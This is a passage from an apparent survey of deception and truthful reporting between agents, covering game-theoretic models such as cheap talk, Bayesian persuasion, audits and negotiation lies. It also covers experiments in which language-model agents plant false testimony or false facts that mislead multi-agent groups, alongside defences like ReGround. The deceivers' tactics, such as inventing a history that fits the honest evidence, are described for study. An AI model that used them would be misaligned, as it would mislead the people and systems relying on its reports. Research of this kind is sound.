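The first test checks the pattern of offers. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers that this type might have made, then compresses each one with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The real sequence passes if its compression ratio falls within the middle range of the simulated ratios, and a setting δ determines how wide that range is. With δ = 0.1, the ratio has to lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and with δ = 0.3, between the 30th and 70th.

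In the second test, the receiver simulates how much it would have earned by now from this type of sender. A similar setting, ω, limits how far the actual total can be from the middle of the simulated totals. Even a total that is too high fails, though Alon and colleagues note that a designer could change this.

If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for good. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops acting on its beliefs about the sender and refuses all further offers, so both sides get nothing for the rest of the game. A sender that can simulate the receiver knows it will carry out this threat, and so has a reason to avoid triggering it.

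The money test would also catch the tow-truck owner who lies only on the two large trips out of ten, whereas counting errors would not. The traveller's total is then −12, and an 80% sensor would do that badly only 4% of the time. With ω = 0.1, the owner would pass the test after the first lie, when the total is −2, because a sensor has a 20% chance of doing that badly by then. He would fail it after the second lie.

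In the bargaining game with the alarm, the sender still deceived the receiver by posing as a random sender, but it had to vary its offers and include some generous ones. With δ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. At the best settings, the receiver's average from the less demanding sender rose from about 0.1 to 0.2 per round. Against the sender that insisted on keeping at least 0.5, the receiver averaged more than 0.1 only when both settings were at their most lenient. Otherwise, the alarm soon went off and both sides earned little.

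Alon and colleagues point out that the sender can simulate the tests and learn exactly how much it can get away with. The damage is limited, because the sender gains from its disguise only if it departs from it at some point. To be completely safe, it would have to make truly random offers, and then the receiver would get about half the money.

### The cost of false alarms

A genuinely random sender can also set off the alarm. With ω = 0.1, the money test rejects roughly the lowest and highest tenths of the totals that such a sender could produce, so the sender has up to a one-in-five chance of failing in each round. The receiver repeats the test every round and never reinstates a type, so this risk accumulates. The probability of a false alarm stayed below 0.5 at the most lenient settings but rose to almost 1 at the strictest.

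Even the lenient settings lowered the receiver's average with a random sender from 0.5 to about 0.4. That loss of 0.1 is about as large as the best gain against a deceptive sender. If both figures apply at the same settings, the alarm is worth having only when more than half of the senders who seem random are deceivers. Alon and colleagues accept that the mechanism is too aggressive and find no settings that work best against all three kinds of sender. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence. A warning before the final break would also help if the two sides could talk.

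The receiver can't tell from the alarm why a sender doesn't fit its model. Alon and colleagues assume that the model is missing only the sender's depth, but the alarm could also go off because the receiver has misjudged the sender's payoffs, or because the sender is unexpectedly generous or thinks less deeply than the receiver assumes. They also suggest that an oversensitive alarm might explain some paranoid thinking in people. On this account, a paranoid person may just be reacting too strongly to small surprises, without reading elaborate plots into others' minds.

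### Scepticism that comes from modelling others

An agent that models a possible deceiver can become sceptical without a built-in alarm for deception. Alon, Schulz, Rosenschein and Dayan showed this in 2023 with a simulated buyer and seller. The buyer disguised its preferences to get a better price, and a seller that reasoned deeply enough learned to reinterpret or ignore what the buyer's choices seemed to reveal. Nobody had programmed either side to lie or to doubt. Both behaviours arose because each side pursued reward while modelling the other.

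The second game in the 2026 paper shows how this works. Chance picks one of two games, and only the row player knows which. The row player chooses top or bottom while the column player chooses left, middle or right, and the table gives what the column player pays the row player. Neither player sees any payments until all 12 rounds are over.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
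| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player chooses top in game 1 and bottom in game 2, because those rows yield more on average against random columns. A level-0 column player can therefore tell from the row player's choice which game it is in, and choose the column where it loses nothing. A level-1 row player exploits this in game 1 by starting with bottom. The column player then concludes that it is in game 2, chooses left, and loses 4.

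A level-2 column player expects the bluff. When the row player chooses bottom, the column player treats this as evidence that they are in game 1 and chooses right, which wins it 2. The row player has no model of a column player that expects bluffs, so it attributes its losses to chance and keeps bluffing. When Alon and colleagues gave the row player the alarm, it noticed that the column player's choices didn't fit its model and switched to the row with the best worst-case payoff, which in game 1 is top, the honest choice. The column player then did best by choosing middle, and neither player won anything from the other.

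Scepticism can be a mistake here too. If the row player in game 2 were a simple one, it would choose bottom honestly. A column player that assumed a bluff would choose right and lose 2, while a trusting one would choose left and lose nothing.

### When both sides have something to hide

Another way to deal with the regress is to look for an equilibrium instead of choosing a depth in advance. Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika (2026), in *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game*, do this for a game between two players, Blue and Red. Blue travels through a network of roads to one of two goals and wants to keep its total cost low. Red wants that cost to be high and can raise the cost of some roads as Blue moves. Only Blue knows its goal, and only Red knows which of two sets of changes it can make. Each watches the other's moves for clues.

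Red sometimes gives up an immediate gain to keep its secret. In one version, where Blue's goal is known, Red has an 80% chance of being a common type and a 20% chance of being a rare one. If Blue knew it faced the rare type, Red would start with a change that only this type can make. When Blue doesn't know, the rare type starts with the same change as the common one. Blue hedges by taking a route that costs 14 against the common type and 29 against the rare one, for an average of 17. Another route would cost 17 against the rare type but 53 against the common one, for an average of 45.8.

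Red's early moves leave Blue's belief at exactly 80%. Red benefits from Blue's uncertainty only to the extent that it makes Blue's journey more expensive, whereas some earlier work treated a 50–50 belief as the ideal result of deception.

Blue similarly hides its goal by sometimes starting along the route it would take to the other goal. The table shows Blue's average cost in equilibrium, depending on who has a secret.

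| Who has a secret | Blue's average cost |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.76 |
| Only Red | 20.3 |
| Only Blue | 14.7 |
| Both | 18.41 |

Blue's secret lowers Blue's cost by about 22% if Red has no secret, but by only 9% if Red has one. Red's secret raises Blue's cost by 8% if Blue has no secret and by 25% if Blue has one. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that, in general, if one player's secret is worth less when both have secrets, the other's is worth more. The proof only rearranges the costs in the four cases, so it doesn't predict which player will benefit.

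Strategies designed for two-sided deception work poorly when only one player has a secret. Against a Red player with no secret, Blue's best deceptive strategy improves Blue's result by 4.06 compared with not deceiving. Blue's two-sided strategy improves it by only 0.32, because it also guards against deception that this Red player can't attempt. Red's two-sided strategy, used against a Blue player with no secret, does 0.67 worse than not deceiving.

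These figures come from one small network, and each player starts with a complete list of the other's possible secrets and the correct probability of each one. If Red could change a road in a way that wasn't on Blue's list, Blue would interpret every move as the work of an opponent it already knew, as the receiver does in the bargaining game.

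## Giving agents reasons to report truthfully

The tow-truck owner lies because he profits from it, so the traveller may be able to stop him by changing what he gains. This defence does not work against noise, since fining the hillside sensor for its mistakes would not make it more accurate. Reputation is one incentive to report truthfully, because a known liar loses future business. Some sources will also reveal part of what they know without any reward or threat.

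### What a biased source reveals for nothing

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, points out that cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, where the messages have nothing to do with the state and the receiver ignores them. If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, as with the traveller and the tow-truck owner, neither side does better in any other equilibrium than in the babbling one.

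Many sources are less hostile. Suppose an innkeeper at the fork knows how long the crew will need to clear the road, and every time from 0 to 10 hours is equally likely. The traveller wants to wait exactly that long. The innkeeper wants him to stay half an hour longer and buy another drink. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual wait and the wait he wants. If the traveller believed an exact figure from him, the innkeeper would add half an hour to it. If the traveller subtracted half an hour to correct for this, the innkeeper would add a full hour, and so on.

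Vaguer statements can still be credible. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the possible states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. The innkeeper can use at most three:

| What the innkeeper says | Time the crew needs | How long the traveller waits |
|---|---|---|
| "Soon" | Up to 1 h 20 min | 40 min |
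| "A few hours" | 1 h 20 min to 4 h 40 min | 3 h |
| "Most of the day" | Over 4 h 40 min | 7 h 20 min |

The traveller waits until the middle of the interval. If the crew needs exactly 1 h 20 min, the innkeeper wants the traveller to wait 1 h 50 min. That is 70 minutes from both 40 minutes and 3 hours, the waits that the first two messages produce, so he is indifferent between them. If the crew needs less time, he prefers to say "soon", because he wants to exaggerate only slightly and the next message would exaggerate too much.

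On a scale from 0 to 1, let *b* be the sender's bias, the amount by which the action he wants exceeds the one the receiver wants. The indifference condition makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one before. If the first has length *x*, then *N* intervals have a total length of *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *x* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

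The innkeeper's bias is 0.05, so the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four. At most three intervals are therefore possible, with cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. At *b* = 0.25, the innkeeper wants the traveller to stay two and a half hours too long, and even two intervals are impossible. He then can't tell the traveller anything useful, although he knows the exact time. This leaves the innkeeper worse off too, because in this model both sides prefer equilibria that convey more information.

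Noise destroys information more gradually. Suppose an electronic sign shows the correct time with probability 1 − ε and a random time otherwise. On average, reading it reduces the variance of the traveller's belief by a fraction (1 − ε)². This fraction is zero only if every reading is random. The innkeeper with a bias of 0.05 reduces the variance by about 81%, as much as a sign that shows a random time on one reading in ten. With a bias of 0.25, he is less useful than a sign that shows a random time on nine readings in ten.

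The traveller may learn more by asking a different question. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The buyer will take at most one, and the value of each good, like the value of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for one good on its own, but the seller can credibly say which is better, since he doesn't care which one he sells. This raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. The result may be fragile, because a seller who even slightly prefers to sell one of the goods might call it better when it isn't.

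### When noise improves communication

Random errors in transmission can make a biased source more informative. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives an example with *b* = 0.1, which for the innkeeper means wanting an extra hour. Without errors, he can convey only two intervals, divided at 3 hours. Suppose instead that he sends a number between 0 and 1, and one time in 126 an error replaces it with a random number. He and the traveller use a code in which two special numbers stand for the middle and long intervals, and any other number means "short".

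An error will almost never produce one of the special numbers, so the traveller can trust them. Any other number may be a real "short" or an error. In equilibrium, "short" means up to 24 minutes, and five out of six such messages are real. The real ones average 12 minutes and the errors average 5 hours, which makes the overall average an hour, so the traveller waits that long.

Errors make the innkeeper willing to say "short". Without them, a traveller who heard "short" would leave after 12 minutes, far too early for the innkeeper, who would claim a longer time instead. With errors, the innkeeper at the 24-minute boundary chooses between a wait of 1 hour and one of 1 h 48 min, and wants 1 h 24 min, exactly halfway between them. The errors also make a third interval possible, with the second boundary at 3 h 12 min.

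The traveller's average loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200 on the scale from 0 to 1. The improvement is less than 3% because the errors cancel most of the benefit of the finer intervals. Blume and colleagues prove that a small enough amount of noise helps for every bias below 0.5 except 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on (1/(2*N*²) for whole numbers *N* above 1). For biases from 0.25 up to 0.5, noise makes some communication possible where there would otherwise be none.

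They trace the idea to an example by Roger Myerson in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two possible states. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state, and if it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Both sides do better than they would with a reliable messenger. Adding random static to an ordinary radio would not be enough to produce this benefit, because both sides have to know the error rate and use a code that suits it. With an unbiased source, the noise would only do harm.

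### Committing to a reporting rule

In cheap talk, the sender decides what to say after learning the state. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, the sender publicly commits, before learning the state, to a rule for what to report in each state.

The standard illustration is a professor who writes recommendation letters. Suppose one student in three is strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor wants every student hired. Without a commitment, he would recommend all of them, so the employer would ignore the letters and hire nobody. If he instead commits to recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones, two-thirds of the students get a letter. Half of those are strong, so the employer is just willing to hire anyone with a letter.

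The professor gets twice as many students hired as he would by recommending only the strong ones, but the employer breaks even. Commitment makes the letters believable, but the professor still designs the rule for his own benefit. A more demanding employer gets better information. If the employer required three in four recommended students to be strong, the professor could recommend at most one in six of the weak ones.

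People in a laboratory behaved roughly this way. Frechette (2017) reports that senders learned to exploit commitment and gave more information to more demanding receivers. Commitment made communication more informative when senders could lie, but less informative when their messages were verifiable. Senders conveyed less information than the theory predicts when messages were unverifiable, and more when they were verifiable.

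*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no letter with real text. One language model plays the professor, who reads a description of the student and writes the letter, and another plays the employer. Each side's strategy is a prompt, which might control how much detail the letter gives. An algorithm finds an equilibrium among the prompts collected so far, looks for new prompts that do better against it, and repeats. The design also puts into words the sender's commitment and the *obedience constraint*, which requires that the receiver do at least as well by following the sender's recommendation as by taking any other action.

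Li and colleagues report that the method reproduced the theory's results in standard problems and found effective persuasion strategies in longer, conversational ones. But the model assumes this commitment. An agent that announces a reporting rule in an ordinary conversation can break it unless someone else can inspect its program or compare its reports with the facts.

### Audits

The traveller can check some reports afterwards and penalise lies. Suppose a lie gains the owner 10 if the traveller doesn't check it and costs him 40 if he does. If the traveller checks a share *q* of reports at random, a lie is worth

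10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 10 − 50*q*

This is negative when *q* is above 0.2, so an agent does better by reporting truthfully if the traveller checks more than 20% of reports. In general, the share of reports checked has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

The traveller needs to check more often when a lie would gain more. If a lie gains 1 on a small trip and 10 on a large one, he needs to check just over 2.4% of reports on small trips and 20% on large ones. For eight small trips and two large ones, he would make about 0.6 checks on average, compared with 2 if he used the large-trip rate for every report. The owner mustn't be able to predict the checks, because if the traveller checked every fifth report, only those reports would be honest.

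Once audits deter lying, the traveller finds no lies and is tempted to save money by stopping the audits, which would make lying profitable again. He therefore has to commit to checking, just as the professor has to commit to his rule. Honest mistakes are also expensive if the penalty applies to every false report. A scout who is wrong 10% of the time and has 20% of his reports checked would pay an average of 0.8 per report in penalties, and might refuse to work without compensation.

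### Signals that liars can't afford

A source can also show that it is honest by doing something that would hurt a liar more. Suppose an honest guide earns 3 from a trip and a liar earns 10 by getting the traveller stuck. If the guide rides along in the truck, an honest one loses 1 in time, while a liar is stranded too and loses 12. If the traveller hires only guides who ride along, an honest guide ends up with a gain of 2 and a liar with a loss of 2.

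This works because honest guides and liars face different costs. A uniform that cost everyone 5 would drive away the honest guides and leave the liars with a profit of 5. An equal cost can still convey information if those with the right information have more to gain by paying it. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studies how senders can add to cheap talk by visibly wasting money.

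Small costs of lying may change little, since Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, finds that the results approach those of pure cheap talk as misreporting becomes less costly. With larger costs, exaggeration need not mislead anyone. Blume and colleagues describe work by Kartik and others in which the sender exaggerates but the receiver can work out the truth, provided the range of possible states has no upper limit. If an innkeeper always claims an extra hour because a bigger lie would cost him too much, a listener who knows this can subtract the hour.

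### Rules that make truth the best report

When a group makes a decision, the rules can remove the benefit of lying. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) discusses one example, the Clarke tax, as a way for computer agents to reach agreement. Suppose three drivers have to travel together and can go left or right. Ana values going left 5 more than going right, while Ben values going right 3 more than going left, and Cara values it 1 more. Each driver reports a value, and the group takes the road with the larger total. A driver whose report changes the result pays the net loss this causes the others.

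Left wins by 5 to 4. Without Ana, right would have won by 4 to 0, so she pays 4 and still gains 1. If Ben falsely reports 5, right wins by 6 to 5. Without him, left would have won by 5 to 1, so he pays 4 for a result worth only 3 to him. No driver acting alone can gain by lying, whatever the others report. However, the tax has to leave the group, because drivers who expected a share of it could have a reason to lie. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe this waste as the price of stability.

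If nobody can check a report against the facts, the traveller can score it against another source's report. Suppose two scouts each identify the blocked road correctly 80% of the time, and nine in ten landslides hit the left road. Paying a fixed reward for matching reports doesn't give the scouts reason to be truthful. A scout who sees the landslide on the right is still more likely to be paid for saying "left", because the other scout will say "left" with probability 0.62.

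The traveller can correct this by paying more for matches on the rarer answer. Honest scouts say "right" 26% of the time and "left" 74% of the time, so he pays 1/0.26 = 3.85 for matching on "right" and 1/0.74 = 1.35 for matching on "left". If the other scout is honest, a scout who sees the landslide on the right now expects 1.48 for telling the truth and 0.83 for lying. A scout who sees it on the left expects 1.06 for telling the truth and 0.83 for lying, so truth is the better report in both cases. But if the tow-truck owner offers a bribe, the traveller has to scale up the payments until the expected gain from telling the truth is larger than the bribe.

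### Lying in negotiations

Early research on software agents examined what they could gain by lying to each other. *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1991) extends a model of negotiation to agents that don't know each other's goals. It finds that agents can benefit from lying in some situations in a simple world of blocks.

*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, by Zlotkin and Rosenschein, includes an example in which two agents want different arrangements of the same blocks. Each would need 8 operations to reach its goal alone, but a joint plan achieves both goals with 8 in total, 2 by one agent and 6 by the other. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the roles, so each does 4 operations on average and saves 4.

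Now suppose the first agent claims to have a less demanding goal that it could achieve alone in only 2 operations. It won't accept a deal that requires more work than that, so the second agent has to take the larger role. The liar saves 6 operations and the other agent saves 2. The liar still gets what it wanted, because the only arrangement that satisfies both the second agent's goal and the liar's false goal also satisfies the liar's true goal.

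Lying can benefit an agent even when the agents can't both reach their goals. In another example, the agents cooperate on a shared subgoal and then toss a coin to decide whose remaining goal to fulfil. By pretending to care less about the shared subgoal, one agent increases its chance of winning the toss from 1/2 to 4/7, which raises its expected gain from 2 to about 2.57.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein designed a truthful mechanism for cases where the goals were known but their value to each agent was not. They couldn't find one for unknown goals in this kind of domain. They proved that in some simpler domains, where agents only divide up tasks, no agent can gain by lying if the agents draw lots to decide who does all the tasks. In other domains of this simpler kind, an agent can often gain by inventing a task.

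Stricter rules can also hurt honest agents. One mechanism cancels the deal if both agents claim that their goals are worth less than the cost of achieving them alone. This discourages false claims, but it also prevents useful deals between agents whose claims are true. A more tolerant version allows these deals and is more efficient, but less stable.

### Mistaken and false rewards in one model

*A Computational Characterization of Multiagent Games with Fallacious Rewards* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) puts honest mistakes and lies into the same framework. The agents play a real game but choose their strategies using a table of rewards that may be wrong.

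To model mistakes, Procaccia and Rosenschein assume that no reward is off by more than ε. An equilibrium is *ε-robust* if it remains an equilibrium under any mistakes within that limit. Each player's action must therefore beat every alternative by at least 2ε, since a mistake could lower its apparent reward by ε and raise another's by the same amount. A computer can find such equilibria quickly, but they rarely exist. Without one, small mistakes can lead to much worse outcomes. In one game, the only equilibrium gives both players 10, but it is robust only to mistakes of up to 0.5. Changing four of the eight rewards by 2 produces a game whose only equilibrium gives both players −10.

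Here, one player lies by reporting false rewards, and the others believe the report. The table gives the true rewards in a small game, with the first player's reward listed first.

| | Second player chooses left | Second player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses up | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| First player chooses down | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the first player chooses down, the second chooses left, and each gets 1. Suppose the first player falsely claims that it would get −1 from choosing down, whatever the other does. The second player then expects it to choose up, and so chooses right. The first player instead chooses down and gets 2, while the second gets 0. A lie can also help everyone. In another example, a false report raises both players' rewards from 1 to 9.

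In a two-player game, a computer can quickly determine whether a player can get more than a given amount by lying. With three or more players, the problem is NP-complete. Procaccia and Rosenschein suggest that manipulation may therefore be less of a concern in larger groups, though they note that the average difficulty is unknown. NP-completeness is weak protection, because a liar needs to find only one profitable lie in the game being played, and many games are small enough to search completely.

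### Where incentives fail

The traveller has to know what a source wants before he can make lying unprofitable. Checking 20% of reports deters an owner who gains 10 from a lie. If a rival haulier secretly pays the owner another 30 for each stranded truck, the traveller has to check 50% of reports.

The penalty also has to be collectable. If the owner has only 5 to lose, the traveller must check more than two-thirds of the owner's reports to deter a lie worth 10. An owner who can return under a new name may have nothing to lose unless he has left a deposit, which some honest owners can't afford.

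Rules that deter one source from lying may fail when two collude. Under the Clarke tax, Ben and Cara can each report 10. Right then wins by 20 to 5 and would still win if either report were removed, so neither of them pays anything. The two scouts can agree to always say "right" and collect 3.85 every time without looking at the road. The traveller could threaten to do something both dislike whenever their reports disagree, but that wouldn't stop them from telling the same lie. Wolitzky adds that such threats don't seem robust even without collusion. When there is only one quantity to report, full honesty can break down if the sources have large biases and each occasionally makes a mistake.

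Finally, the source has to respond to incentives. The people in Frechette's experiment did, but less than the theory predicts. If the source is a software agent, a fine may fall on its owner and not affect the program until someone changes it. If the program's lying is a fixed habit, it will continue at any audit rate, and the traveller would do better to estimate how often the program is wrong, as with the hillside sensor.

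## Experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads instructions and messages, then writes the agent's next message or action. Developers often run several agents together to pool information from different documents or tools. Without a built-in method for weighing reports, the result depends on how the model treats text written by other agents.

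Some early experiments measured how much a bad agent harms a group without separating the possible causes of its bad behavior. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2024) grouped clumsy agents with malicious ones. Such a design can't show whether a lie does more harm than a mistake, or than no report at all. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) studied deception specifically, in a system that combines the answers of several models. A single deceptive agent cancelled the gain from combining answers, as Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) note in *Can AI Agents Agree?* More recent experiments vary missing and false information separately.

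### Five witnesses and one deceiver

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents puzzles that no member could solve alone. Each puzzle is a story in which an object moves three to five times, and the group has to work out where it ends up. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move, but neither knows that it is the last. Mason sees the turnip go into the bottle but misses the final move, so his honest report is out of date. Lucas, Mason and either Amelia or Ella, the fifth agent, can work out the answer together.

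Each agent first answers privately from what it has seen. It then reads everyone's testimony and answers again. Three rounds of public discussion follow, with another private answer after each. An agent can always answer "unknown".

In the honest condition, all five agents report truthfully. In the deceptive condition, one of the two agents that saw the last move gives a false account and keeps to it. Hannah, for example, claims that the turnip later went back into the bottle. In other stories, the deceiver claims to have watched longer than it did, or presents an old private message as a recent one. Each kind of lie appears in 40 of the 120 stories.

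Yan and colleagues ran every story under both conditions with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, using five copies of the same model in each group. This gave 360 runs per condition. The table shows the final answers of the four agents other than the potential deceiver. Three votes count as a majority.

| Result | All honest | One deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
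| Majority for the deceiver's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| Majority for another location | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| No agreed location | 22.5% | 42.2% |

Adding a deceiver made correct majorities much rarer with all three models. Of the three, groups of Grok 4.5 agents did best when everyone was honest and worst with a deceiver, and their rate of correct majorities fell by 79 percentage points. Evidently, agents can be good at combining honest evidence and still be misled by a lie.

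However, the fall to 14.2% probably overstates how badly the agents reasoned. The instructions said that at most one participant might be unreliable, and Yan and colleagues checked that each deceptive story left exactly two consistent histories, one ending at the true location and the other at the false one. Pooling the evidence therefore couldn't identify the true location, just as Ana couldn't tell whether Ben or the scout was lying. For most of the honest agents, "unknown" was the best-supported answer, so some of the groups that reached no agreement may have reasoned well. The clearer failure is that 43.3% of groups settled on the false location.

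Hannah's lie has an advantage over a simple denial because it doesn't contradict what Lucas saw. It adds a later move, so an agent that takes every report at face value will conclude that the turnip is in the bottle. This may explain why the false testimony was so successful. The three agents that hadn't seen the last move cited the deceiver and the honest witness about equally often, but the share of their public statements that adopted the deceiver's answer rose to 70.7%, while the share that adopted the honest witness's answer fell to 25.4%. Invented moves also did more harm than the other two kinds of lie in the GPT-5.5 groups.

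About 85% of the final gap in correct majorities between honest and deceived groups was present as soon as the agents had read the testimony, before any discussion. Discussion then mostly strengthened whichever answer was ahead. It raised the share of correct majorities by 10.8 percentage points in honest groups and the share of false majorities by 15.8 points in deceived ones.

Yan and colleagues also traced which testimony each agent's statements relied on, directly or through other agents' messages. Of the agents that relied only on the true testimony in the first round, 83% had also taken up the false testimony by the second. Only 38% of those that started with the false testimony took up the true one. Even among agents that had taken up both testimonies, fewer than 45% voted for the true location.

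### When the deceiver leaves

A deceiver can harm a group by withholding what it knows, by making a false report, or by continuing to argue for that report. To separate these effects, Yan and colleagues ran the 120 stories again with GPT-5.5 and removed the key agent before the discussion. Before leaving, the agent gave true testimony in the Honest-Exit condition, no relevant information in Null-Exit, and false testimony in False-Exit.

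Groups in Null-Exit reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 runs, or 77.5%, about as often as in the honest conditions. Losing the source therefore did little harm, since the other four agents had enough evidence between them. In False-Exit, the figure fell to 30.8%, close to the result when the deceiver stayed. The false report itself seems to have caused most of the drop. It added a second history to the one consistent history that groups had when the report was missing.

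Honest agents kept spreading the false testimony after the deceiver left. In the last round of False-Exit, 273 of them still cited it, and 197 of those adopted its answer. When the deceiver stayed, the false testimony spread further and almost no agents relied only on true testimony, but the final votes changed little. A system that expels a deceiver would therefore also need to find the messages that rely on what the deceiver said.

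False-Exit is also informative about honest mistakes, because if Hannah had sincerely misremembered and then left, the others would have received the same message and had no reason to respond differently. Her message is so harmful because the designers chose a falsehood that fits the other evidence. No condition had the source name a wrong location at random, and such an error would probably have been easier to detect. The experiment therefore separates the effect of false information from that of missing information, but it doesn't measure how much a deceiver gains by choosing the error.

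In a further test, Yan and colleagues added three observers that had seen none of the events. (The researchers don't name the model.) When the observers read the finished discussions of deceived groups, they reached 32 correct majorities, compared with 31 for the participants, but only 18 false ones, compared with 51. When the observers joined the discussion, false majorities in the combined group fell by 90%, but correct majorities became rarer too. The observers cited both testimonies about as often as the participants did but rarely adopted either.

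Yan and colleagues describe the observers as cautious but not corrective. Caution was arguably right, because the testimony didn't show which history was true. Such observers would be useful where acting on a false answer is worse than having no answer, but they can't supply evidence that the group lacks.

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 ran on a low reasoning setting, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran without reasoning. More reasoning might make agents less ready to accept the false account, although it couldn't show which of two histories was true if the evidence supported both equally. Each model played each story only once per condition, and the deceiver followed a fixed story. A deceiver that adapted its story to the discussion might do more harm, or might contradict itself.

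### Scattered facts and false facts

*Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of dividing true information among agents from the effect of adding false information. The experiments use medical cases and disaster reports. Each agent has private notes and can read a set of shared notes. The researchers plant false facts that support one particular wrong answer in one agent's private notes, in the shared notes, or in both. The agent with false notes is not instructed to deceive anyone. It passes on what it has, so this is a case of honest error, although the researchers chose the false facts to mislead.

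The researchers scored both the group's answer to a question and the accuracy of the record the group would carry into its next task. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for GPT-4o on medical cases that required private information.

| Information available | Accuracy of the record | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and true | 0.887 | 0.910 |
| True, but divided among agents | 0.583 | 0.797 |
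| Divided, with one agent's notes partly false | 0.560 | 0.714 |
| Divided, with the shared notes partly false | 0.296 | 0.671 |
| Divided, with both partly false | 0.287 | 0.627 |

Dividing the information did considerable harm even when all of it was true. False facts in one agent's notes lowered the accuracy of the answer by another 8 points but hardly changed the record. False facts in the shared notes roughly halved the score for the record. Wan and colleagues created the two kinds of false notes differently, so these figures can't show which kind is more harmful in general.

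A group can also answer correctly and still keep a false record. Across seven models and three sets of cases, ordinary groups answered 64.7% of questions correctly but identified the misled agent only 14.3% of the time, and their records scored 43.1%. Many questions didn't depend on the false facts. Wan and colleagues found those facts in 14% to 19% of the explanations for correct answers, compared with 61% to 72% for wrong ones.

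False information in a group's record can affect its later work even when the group has answered correctly. Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases where this had happened and asked for a broader plan covering diagnosis and treatment. In 43% of these cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the true facts. A run of correct answers is therefore weak evidence that a group's sources are sound.

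Their defence, ReGround, changes the order in which agents use information by having them compare their private notes before they see the shared ones. When two agents' notes conflict, the others supply evidence for or against each, and the one with less support becomes a suspect. After several rounds, the system scores every suspect against evidence from the agents that aren't suspects. It then splits the shared notes into single facts, keeps those that trusted sources support, and adds the trusted private information. The group answers the question from this new record.

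On medical cases that could be answered from the shared notes, ReGround increased how often GPT-5 identified the misled agent from 10.9% to 55.6% and raised the score for the record from 0.332 to 0.787. Correct answers rose only from 86.2% to 88.9%, which is expected if many questions do not depend on the false facts. When several agents had false notes, ReGround raised performance from 45.2% to 60.8%.

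ReGround has an advantage in these tests because Wan and colleagues wrote each falsehood so that the complete set of true facts could refute it. Hannah's story about the turnip can't be refuted that way, so comparing notes would probably help much less there. ReGround also removes shared claims that no trusted source supports, and some of those may be true.

### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz and colleagues studied a simpler task in which the agents have nothing to find out. Each agent starts with a number from 0 to 50, and the group has to agree on one number. No agent has a reason to prefer any number over another. In every round, agents propose a number, explain their choice and vote on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid if all the honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

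The agents ran on fairly small models, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 or 16. In 600 runs without any malicious agent, they reached valid agreement only 41.6% of the time. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16. A simple program could solve this version every time by having all the agents adopt the lowest starting number.

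The larger model reached agreement in 59.1% of runs when its instructions warned that malicious agents might be present, and in 75.4% when they stated that every agent was honest. Some of the gap may therefore come from the reassurance rather than the warning.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones that used the larger model, and ran each setting 25 times. Valid agreement became even rarer. The honest agents usually ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid result.

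This doesn't show that such groups resist manipulation. The malicious agents were instructed to prevent agreement and won if time ran out, so they had no reason to steer the group towards a particular number. With four of them present, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop before the game could end. Yan and colleagues' deceiver did have a preferred answer, and groups adopted it in 43.3% of runs. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one malicious strategy and two models from the same family. Their malicious agents also had to send everyone the same message, which makes agreement easier than in the problem for which the classical thresholds were derived.

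### Letting the receiver judge

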